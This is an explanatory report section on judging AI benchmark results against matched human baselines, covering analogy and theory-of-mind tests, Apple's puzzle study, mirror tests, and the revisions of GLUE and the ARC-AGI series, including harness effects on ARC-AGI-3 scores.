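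Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had 3,000 questions when it was released in January 2025. Scale AI, which made it with the Center for AI Safety, later removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them from a reserve, leaving 2,500. A separate project, HLE-Verified, sorted the questions into verified, revised and uncertain. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

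A model may score higher on HLE-Diamond than on the full exam because wrong answer keys had lowered its score, or because the remaining questions are easier. For questions whose wording did not change, anyone with the model's stored answers can separate these effects. Grading those answers with the old key and then with the new one shows how much the corrections changed the score. Comparing the old-key score on those questions with the old-key score on the full exam shows the effect of selecting those questions. Reworded questions need new answers from the model.

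## Comparisons with people under the same conditions

A test question can demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure, even if its answer key is correct and its grader is fair. One way to check is to give the question to people who have the ability. If they fail a revised test as often as the machine does, the revision has made the test harder without isolating the ability. If they use the same shortcut as the machine, then using the shortcut doesn't prove that a solver lacks the ability.

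A fair comparison needs a matched human baseline, which is the score of people who got the same items, instructions and aids as the machine. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about how well algorithms do depend on rigorous comparisons of this sort. When somebody alters a test, the baseline also allows a simple subtraction:

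excess drop = machine's drop − people's drop.

If a machine's score falls from 85% to 65% and people's average score falls from 90% to 75%, only 5 points of the machine's 20-point drop need an explanation specific to machines. This is a rough guide, because a five-point drop from 95% may mean something different from a five-point drop from 50%.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines and asked when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial.

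Firestone proposed making comparisons "species-fair", for instance by giving people a machine's constraints. An image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "that's just noise" as a person can. When it confidently labels a pattern that looks like meaningless noise to us, it may still see the pattern partly as we do. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such patterns, and people did much better than chance.

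Someone defending a machine can misuse the distinction between competence and performance by attributing every failure to performance, much as a critic can dismiss any success as a trick. The defender should therefore identify what hindered the machine, remove it, and show that the score recovers.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics examine machines' scores sceptically but rarely ask how the human equivalent was chosen and scored. Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, adults understand that other people can't see everything they see, but in a 2003 experiment by Keysar and colleagues, most adults at least once took an instruction to refer to an object that they knew the speaker didn't know about. If one such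 error proved that a machine had no concept of other minds, it would prove the same about most of the people in that experiment.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter, who changed his mind about chess, also invented a kind of puzzle called a letter-string analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had solved 60%, for example, that ratio would put GPT-3 at about 73%. GPT-3 also beat students on grids of digits with one cell missing, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them. An article in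 The Psychologist from their laboratory explains that they wrote new problems because they didn't know which texts the models had been trained on.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string puzzles are common on the web. They used a shuffled alphabet, beginning x y l k w b, and steps of two letters, so that x y l k changes to x y l b. When they showed GPT-3's poor results to Taylor Webb, he expected people to find these problems much harder too. But 121 students did about as well on them as on the ordinary problems. GPT-3 got less than 10% on four of the six problem types. It kept up with the students on the other two, which only require deleting or rearranging existing letters.

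*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet systematically by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's scores barely changed as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' scores fell. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in a new alphabet, so it had not simply ignored the instructions.

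Lewis and Mitchell's participants also did better on the ordinary alphabet than Webb's students had, well enough to outperform GPT-3 there too. GPT-3's scores were close to those Webb and colleagues had reported, so the original finding that GPT-3 outperforms people depended partly on which people took the test. Webb's students had taken part for course credit, whereas Lewis and Mitchell paid participants only if they passed attention checks.

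A larger study by the same two researchers, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added harder letter strings, digit grids and stories:

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest kind, all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with one complication, such as reversed order | 35.8% | 27.1% |
| Letter strings with three complications | 26.0% | 19.5% |
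| Digit grids, last cell missing | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| The same grids with symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Digit grids, any cell missing | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Matching stories with the same causal structure | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| The same stories, right answer reworded | 69.9% | 72.2% |

Rewording the stories lowered GPT-4's score by about 14 points, but it also lowered people's scores by more than 8. The difference is between five and six points, which could be luck with only 18 stories, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had matched sentences rather than causes. The effect of answer order is a better objection. GPT-4 was right every time the correct story came first and 72% of the time when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

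Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled-alphabet problems require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly, and that counting isn't analogy. On Hodel and West's alphabet, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. An earlier draft of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), lists 50 errors in 120 problems for the version with code, or 58% correct. The researchers hadn't told the model to use code for counting, and when they told it not to use code, it solved 22.5%.

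Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had ruled arithmetic out of these puzzles decades earlier, so this wasn't a requirement invented after the fact. But the same rule can also help the other side, because if the model can solve a puzzle only by counting, the puzzle tests something its inventors meant to leave out.

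Both sides' checks on GPT-4 can be right. The model could name the next letter, but it identified how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time, and a solver has to notice the distance in the example before applying it. Webb and colleagues identified counting as an obstacle, and GPT-4's score recovered when code removed it. This is good evidence that low scores on the shuffled alphabet don't show a general inability to see analogies, but it isn't conclusive. The code turned the strange alphabet into ordinary numbers (5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9), which may have made the analogy easier as well as the counting. A cleaner test would give the model a list of each letter's neighbours, without any numbers.

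Trouble with counting can't explain GPT-4's drop on the digit grids. When the missing cell could be anywhere, GPT-4 lost 33.3 points and people gained 5.6, an excess drop of almost 39 points. Yet GPT-4 correctly said where the gap was in all nine cases. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, so it can't have been reciting familiar number sequences. GPT-4 may have been able to continue a pattern but not work back to an earlier gap in it. That would be a limitation, but a narrower one than being unable to reason by analogy.

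These models were from 2022 and 2023. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that later models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored about 90% on analogies, but the analogies came from a different test, so the score doesn't show how those models would do with a moved gap.

### False beliefs

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one standard test, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label, and the test-taker has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded from tests like this that GPT-3.5 performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

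In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her the bag held popcorn and she believed it, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

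Results from single stories are unreliable. When asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag story, the model correctly favoured popcorn, but Ullman had at first reported the opposite because of an extra space in the prompt. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the complaint that Ullman had altered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. Shapira and colleagues addressed this by altering Kosinski's stories systematically, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time when the containers were transparent.

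Kosinski also made the test stricter. In the version published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it correctly answered questions about matching stories in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss this result in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). The model that Kosinski had earlier compared to nine-year-olds solved only 20%. Kosinski's own results were thus some of the best evidence that Ullman had been right about that model.

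Later studies gave people and models the same tests. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used established tests with 1,907 people and several models, and GPT-4 matched people at tracking false beliefs and beat them at recognizing irony. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns that GPT-4 had probably trained on the older tests, which few people have read. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found that GPT models often outperformed children aged seven to ten. Neither result explains the failures with transparent containers.

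Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause by adding one small hint at a time. In their stories, a character finds a mislabelled transparent container, is delighted, and "loves eating" one of two foods:

| Change to the story | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20.0% |
| She also looks at the container | 40.4% |
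| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27.1% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 55.7% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently choosing the label. Pi and colleagues concluded that it had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises the contents. This resembles the counting reply, since adding the missing step restores the score. But counting has little to do with analogy, whereas understanding that people know about what they see is a large part of theory of mind. The last hint tells the model what the character knows, so it removes the obstacle and also much of what the test was meant to measure.

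These altered stories also need a human baseline, because readers may suspect that the label matters if a story about a transparent container mentions it. Most adults would probably still choose the food that the character can see, but if a third of them chose the one named on the label, GPT-4's failures would seem much less surprising.

### Should one failure outweigh twenty successes?

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than the successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it memorised the easy answers.

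The example is persuasive partly because we imagine the machine working under good conditions. Most adults who can multiply would also fail 213 × 261 if they had to answer at once without paper. With paper and a few minutes, most would get 55,593, so a failure would be stronger evidence that someone can't multiply. How much we can learn from a failure therefore depends on how often a capable solver would fail under the same conditions.

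We can use the Bayesian method from earlier in the report to weigh passes on ordinary items against a failure on an altered one. Suppose capable systems pass each ordinary item 95% of the time, and systems that have merely memorised similar items pass 90% of the time. Twenty passes multiply the odds of capability by (0.95 / 0.90)²⁰, or about 3. Now suppose capable systems fail an altered item 5% of the time and memorisers fail it 80% of the time. A single failure divides the odds by 16, which more than cancels the twenty passes. But if capable systems fail the altered item 40% of the time, a failure only halves the odds, and the twenty passes still outweigh it.

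Ullman's argument works for altered items that capable solvers almost never fail. Testing people on the same items under the same conditions gives a direct estimate of how often people fail them. The argument also assumes that the critic didn't try many alterations and report only the failures, so the systematic version by Shapira and colleagues is stronger evidence than Ullman's original stories.

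### Apple's puzzles

Nobody had measured that rate for the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that researchers at Apple published in June 2025. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, made them steadily longer, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

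Alex Lawsen, who listed the language model Claude Opus as co-author, replied within days with two main objections. The first concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. The second objection was that the longest Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit. Models could solve 15 discs when asked for a short program that would print the moves.

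Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but anyone can check that the large crossing puzzles are impossible. Those items should be removed, just as a question with a wrong answer key should be. The output limit could explain failures with 15 discs, which need some 330,000 tokens if each move takes about 10, far more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit of 64,000. But the model was already failing with 10 discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens. It also failed the crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* later restricted the crossing puzzles to solvable ones and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs, but still went wrong in the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

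Gary Marcus, a psychologist who welcomed Apple's findings, conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. A single illegal move spoils the whole solution, so someone who gets each move right 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). We would conclude that this person sometimes loses their place, not that they can't reason.

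The Apple team's better argument was that the models did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. A patient adult with written instructions and wooden discs could probably finish, but the discs would show the current position after every move. A model that writes a list of moves has to keep track of the position itself. A matched comparison would either have people write out all 255 moves without discs or give the model the current position after each move. Until somebody does that, the collapse is good evidence that these models couldn't carry out long procedures reliably in text, but weak evidence that their reasoning is an illusion.

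### A fish in front of a mirror

Animal researchers have had the same argument. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked chimpanzees' faces while they were unconscious and then gave them a mirror. The chimpanzees touched the marks, and Gallup took this as evidence that they recognised themselves. Passing this "mark test" came to count as a sign of self-awareness.

In 2019 Kohda and colleagues reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, could pass the mirror test. They injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats after looking in the mirror. They did not scrape when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror. Kohda and colleagues didn't conclude that the fish were self-aware, and left open whether the result was evidence of self-awareness or a reason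 to doubt the test.

Gallup doubted that the fish had recognised themselves, because a brown spot looks like a parasite and the injection might have irritated the skin. The primatologist Frans de Waal questioned the test itself, and recommended that researchers stop treating the mirror as decisive and look for degrees of self-awareness. In 2006 he had co-written a report that one of three elephants tested recognised itself in a mirror. Anyone who finds the result from three of four fish unconvincing because the sample is small should have doubted the elephant result for the same reason.

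Gallup's objections were specific enough to test. In 2022 Kohda and colleagues reported that all 14 new fish with brown marks scraped their throats, again only with a mirror. Seeing another marked fish didn't make them scrape, so they weren't just reacting to the sight of a parasite. Deeper injections did make them scrape without a mirror, which suggests that the ordinary ones hadn't irritated them. Blue and green marks had no effect. A fish may have no reason to care about a blue spot, though a critic could call the scraping a narrow trick.

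Children in Western countries usually pass the mirror mark test by the age of two. When Broesch and colleagues tried a version of it in Kenya, only 2 of 82 children between 18 months and six years old passed. Those children surely knew who they were, and many froze in front of the mirror. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that anyone lacks self-awareness. But the Kenyan results show only that the test misses some who have the ability, so they don't help interpret a pass by a fish. Passing is good evidence that the fish connect the image with their own bodies, which may be much less than what people usually mean by self-awareness.

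### When human scores don't carry over

Kosinski argued that we must either accept that language models have theory of mind or admit that the tests psychologists have used on children for decades are invalid. Ullman rejected both options. A test can be valid for people and invalid for machines, because the two may produce their answers in different ways. In people, quick and accurate arithmetic tends to go with other kinds of reasoning, so an employer might reasonably use an arithmetic test to choose clerks. A pocket calculator would get full marks without being able to do that other reasoning, but the test would still be useful for choosing among people.

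A critic can legitimately reject a pass because the machine produced its answers without the ability being tested, if the critic describes how it produced them and shows that it did so. Ullman did part of this. He noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to answer according to the label whenever the character read it at the end of the story, and he wrote stories where following the label gives the wrong answer.

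A human baseline also has limits when a machine fails a test, because it can't reveal an obstacle that people don't face. People's high scores on the shuffled alphabets showed that the items were clear and that a person who understands analogies can solve them. The scores couldn't show that a machine with the same understanding would solve them too, because GPT-4 had trouble seeing how far apart two letters are, which people find easy. Finding such an obstacle takes a separate experiment on the machine, such as supplying code or spelling out an inference.

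Scoring below people also doesn't prove that a machine lacks an ability. Hodel and West point out that adults would beat children on these analogies, and nobody would infer that children can't reason by analogy. They used their human scores only to check that the altered problems were reasonable, and judged GPT-3 by how far its score fell from its earlier one. But a claim that a machine is as good as people depends on the human score. Anyone making that claim should report which people took the test, what they were paid and what aids they had, since Lewis and Mitchell reversed the original result on the ordinary alphabet without changing the machine.

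## Successive tests of the same ability over time

Outsiders can't easily judge a single revision, because someone correcting a fault in the test and someone protecting an opinion may write the same new items. If the same people revise a test several times, outsiders can check from the record whether they explained each new version, whether a machine could pass it, and whether they admitted it when one did.

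### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, one of the benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticised for its broad aims, came out in 2018. It averages a system's scores on nine language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, while people averaged 87.1.

In 2019, Alex Wang, Samuel Bowman and others from the team behind GLUE published a harder successor, SuperGLUE. They said the best systems now scored too high on GLUE for it to measure further progress. They did not dispute those scores, and reported that systems had beaten people on four of the nine tasks. For SuperGLUE, they looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not. People averaged 89.8, almost 20 points more than a system based on BERT. Two systems overtook the human score in January 2021.

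In the summer of 2019, machines scored slightly better than people on GLUE, a test of language understanding, and much worse on its replacement, SuperGLUE. The second result was no reason to doubt the first, since SuperGLUE's tasks were selected because machines did them badly. Such replacements are routine because tests often saturate.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The ARC-AGI series is harder to judge, because its makers want to measure how far machines are from general intelligence. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 with the paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much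 experience it had. If two students get the same mark in Spanish, one after a month of lessons and the other after five years, the first has learned more efficiently.

The test is designed to limit how much experience helps by making every puzzle unfamiliar and giving only a few examples of its rule. In one public puzzle, each example pairs a three-by-three grid of coloured and black cells with a nine-by-nine answer grid. The answer grid has nine blocks, arranged like the cells of the small grid. If a cell is coloured, the block in the same position is a copy of the whole small grid, and all other blocks are black.

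Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Machines scored much lower for years. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

### o3 and the second version

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public training puzzles, scored 75.7% on a hidden set within a cost limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet accepted the result immediately. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

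ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which announced this result, also said that a second, harder version was coming in 2025. ARC Prize is the nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run the tests and their prize competitions. It had explained its reasons for a new version before the pass, which counts against reading the announcement as goalpost moving, though it may look that way. Two weeks earlier, its report on the 2024 competition had listed faults in the first version and said that a second was in preparation. One fault was that the entries to the 2020 contest, taken together, had solved 49% of the private puzzles, so much of the test was open to brute-force search.

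The competition's grand prize did not go to o3 either, although its score of 87.5% exceeded the required 85%. The prize was only for open-source systems that were cheap to run, and o3 met neither condition. These conditions predated o3's result and only affect who can receive the money, so they don't change what the score shows about o3.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules, such as several rules that apply in sequence or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, and describes the test as 100% solvable by people. A typical person could still score below 100%, because up to ten people tried each puzzle and it could qualify even if eight of them failed.

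Leading models took about a year to approach human level on the test. In the open competition, the best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on December 4 (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

### ARC puzzles in the training data

By March 2026 the organizers doubted that scores on the first two versions still meant what they used to. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents their evidence, from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't say which colour each digit in the grids stood for, but Gemini's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's own software uses.

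The pairing is arbitrary, so Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC material. But the public puzzles and their colours are all over the web, so knowing the colours doesn't show that Gemini had seen any private puzzle or that what it had seen raised its score. The organizers also believe that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on so many computer-generated puzzles of the same kind that the private ones were no longer unfamiliar. They describe how a developer could do this, by having a model write puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, but Gemini's knowledge of the colours doesn't show that any developer did.

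If they are right, Chollet's definition gives a principled reason to discount the scores, because it counts experience against a result. He wrote the definition in 2019, before any model could have prompted it. The discount should then apply to everybody. NVIDIA's team, which won the 2025 competition with 24%, had also trained on synthetic puzzles. It earned its prize under the rules, but its score is subject to the same doubt as Gemini's.

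### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The player has to learn the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The organizers wanted to test these skills because solvers of the older puzzles get all the information at the start.

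The score also changed. The first two versions counted correct answers, while the third counts moves. If a good human player needs h moves to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1, and an unfinished level scores zero. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In this respect the third version is closer to the 2019 definition than the first, because moves are a measure of how much experience the player needed.

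At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Its performance was very poor, though slightly better than the scoring rule makes it look. In a game with five levels, the easy first level counts for only a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using 3.7 times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.5%.

The human baseline is also demanding. For each level, ARC Prize ranked players by their number of moves, leaving out those who gave up. It then used someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical person who finishes, which is well above what most people do on a first attempt. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

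The scores rose quickly. The table gives results on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models, with two kinds of harness (the software around a model during a test):

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
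| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra would score 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. The score therefore doesn't mean that Astra failed 37.3% of the levels.

### Is memory part of the ability?

Most of the revisions in this report made a test harder for machines to pass, or at least withdrew credit from a machine that had already passed. But the second column of harness scores exists because of a revision in the machines' favour.

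At launch, ARC Prize decided to test models with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible because it had found that harnesses written for particular games could raise scores without making a model better at new ones. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses measure the ingenuity of the people who write them.

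In July OpenAI objected that the official software was also making its model perform worse. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

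The complaint was specific, and anyone with access to the model could check it. OpenAI had a motive for making it, but later results support it, since Google's and Anthropic's models also gained a lot from their makers' harnesses. The main weakness of OpenAI's experiment is that it used only the public games, which developers can study. It is also hard to say what score on the hidden games would match 38.3% on the public ones, because the public games are easier according to the launch report but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy.

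Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported much higher scores on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. But they reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average even if second attempts are typically no better than first ones. Their harness also gives the model a method for learning the game, and finding such a method is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

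The two settings that OpenAI turned on, by contrast, only let the model remember its recent thinking. They contain no method for ARC's games and no information about them, and OpenAI uses them for all kinds of work.

ARC Prize responded in September by testing GPT-6 Astra in two setups, and it now reports results for both. In the standard harness, a model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. Both runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy, so the organizers relaxed that rule as well.

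Publishing both scores lets readers compare models on the same harness, but many still compared scores from different ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. The harness also affects the ranking. Based on the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and slightly behind it with the providers' own harnesses.

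The 99.9% result is the better evidence for the claim that a machine learns a new game as efficiently as a person, because a test of learning over hundreds of moves assumes that the learner can remember. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same procedure and the same information. Its human testers also got no instructions, but they could remember their plans from one move to the next. The 62.7% result is better evidence of what the model can do through a plain interface that treats every company's model alike.

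Someone could object that writing good notes is part of intelligence, so a really capable model should manage with them. ARC Prize could check whether that demand is reasonable by testing people with the same memory limits. A relay of people could play each game, with each player seeing the recent moves, making one move and leaving a note for the next player. If these teams scored about 60%, a model that scored 62.7% would be doing as well as people under the same limits.

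With its reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. If there was no private reasoning to preserve in that run, the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps a better record of the game. The harness made a large difference, but the published scores don't show which part of it was responsible.

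### Can anyone pass for good?

The organizers themselves call the gap they want to measure "definitionally a moving target". A critic could reply that a test can never be passed for good if its makers redesign it after every pass.

The dates don't fit that description very well. ARC Prize released games from the third version in July 2025, when the second was far from solved. By July 2026, two months before Astra's pass, it was already working on a fourth, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Its policy is to publish a new version roughly every year, a schedule that can't be a reaction to any particular pass. It does this partly because private puzzles slowly leak when companies' models take the test.

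ARC Prize also stated in advance, in its launch report, that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on private games it was seeing for the first time. When Astra did this in September, using its provider's harness, the organizers wrote that it "clears this bar" and reported that it had used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised the result in OpenAI's launch announcement. If the organizers had wanted to protect the conclusion that machines can't learn, they would probably not have set a criterion in advance and then acknowledged that a system had met it.

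The harness rule is the weakest part of ARC Prize's record. In March, the organizers presented the scores below 1% as a measure of how far machines were from human adaptability. At least some of that gap came from software that made the models forget, so failing was weak evidence that a model couldn't explore or plan. ARC Prize corrected this within six months, after a company with an interest in the result pointed it out.

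So machines can pass each version for good, and they have, but passing any one version doesn't establish that they have general intelligence. ARC Prize and Knoop both declined to draw that conclusion from Astra's score, and the organizers say they had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove it. Their position is consistent, but it would remain so if they repeated it forever. To be open to refutation, they need to say what would make them stop saying this.

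In his post about o3, Chollet wrote that we will know general intelligence has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule the series of tests has an end point, and each new version is an attempt to find out whether that point has been reached. If the organizers look for such tasks and find none, they have to concede that general intelligence has arrived.

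Since the organizers look for tasks that machines fail, low scores on a new version are weak evidence of how large the remaining gap is. The time machines take to catch up is more informative. They took about five years on the first version, about a year on the second and less than six months on the third. The comparison is rough, since the harness changed during the third, but a critic who cites the series as evidence of what machines lack should also mention that the gaps are closing faster.

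The fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, will show whether the organizers are still testing the same ability. Faisal reports that they plan to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. After Astra passed, they also spoke of evaluating open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Those are sensible things to measure, but most people have never invented anything of note, and no ordinary person can improve an AI system. If untrained people find ARC-AGI-4 easy, as they did the earlier versions, a machine that fails it will still have a gap by Chollet's rule. If they don't, the organizers will have switched from testing what everybody can do to testing what exceptional people can do, and failing it would not show that a machine falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

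*Summits and Goalposts* treats the whole series of tests as progressive in Lakatos's sense, and so predicts that the fourth version will be legitimate. That judgment was fair for the first three versions, each of which came with a positive account of what it measured. But nobody has seen the fourth, so it is too early to call it progressive.

### Objections that are older than the pass

Nobody redesigned the Turing test after machines passed it, but many people denied that passing meant much. In Alan Turing's 1950 version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran a controlled version in 2025, in which judges talked to both at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it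 as the human 73% of the time.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends on the pass mark, though the 73% it scored with the persona meets any mark that people usually propose. Without the persona, judges chose it as the human only 36% of the time. That is below the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference, but it meets the figure in Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000 judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

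In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent at all. He imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence, and he concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. He published this 44 years before Jones and Bergen's study, so he can't have been making excuses for its result.

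Block's argument still isn't a good reason to dismiss GPT-4.5's pass. His machine would have to store every sensible conversation. If a conversation had just 500 points at which two sensible continuations were possible, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-4.5 can't be such a machine, and a machine nobody can build hardly affects the severity of the test. Block showed that passing the test can't define intelligence, but a pass might still be good evidence of it. A critic who uses his argument against GPT-4.5 still has to show how the model produced its replies.

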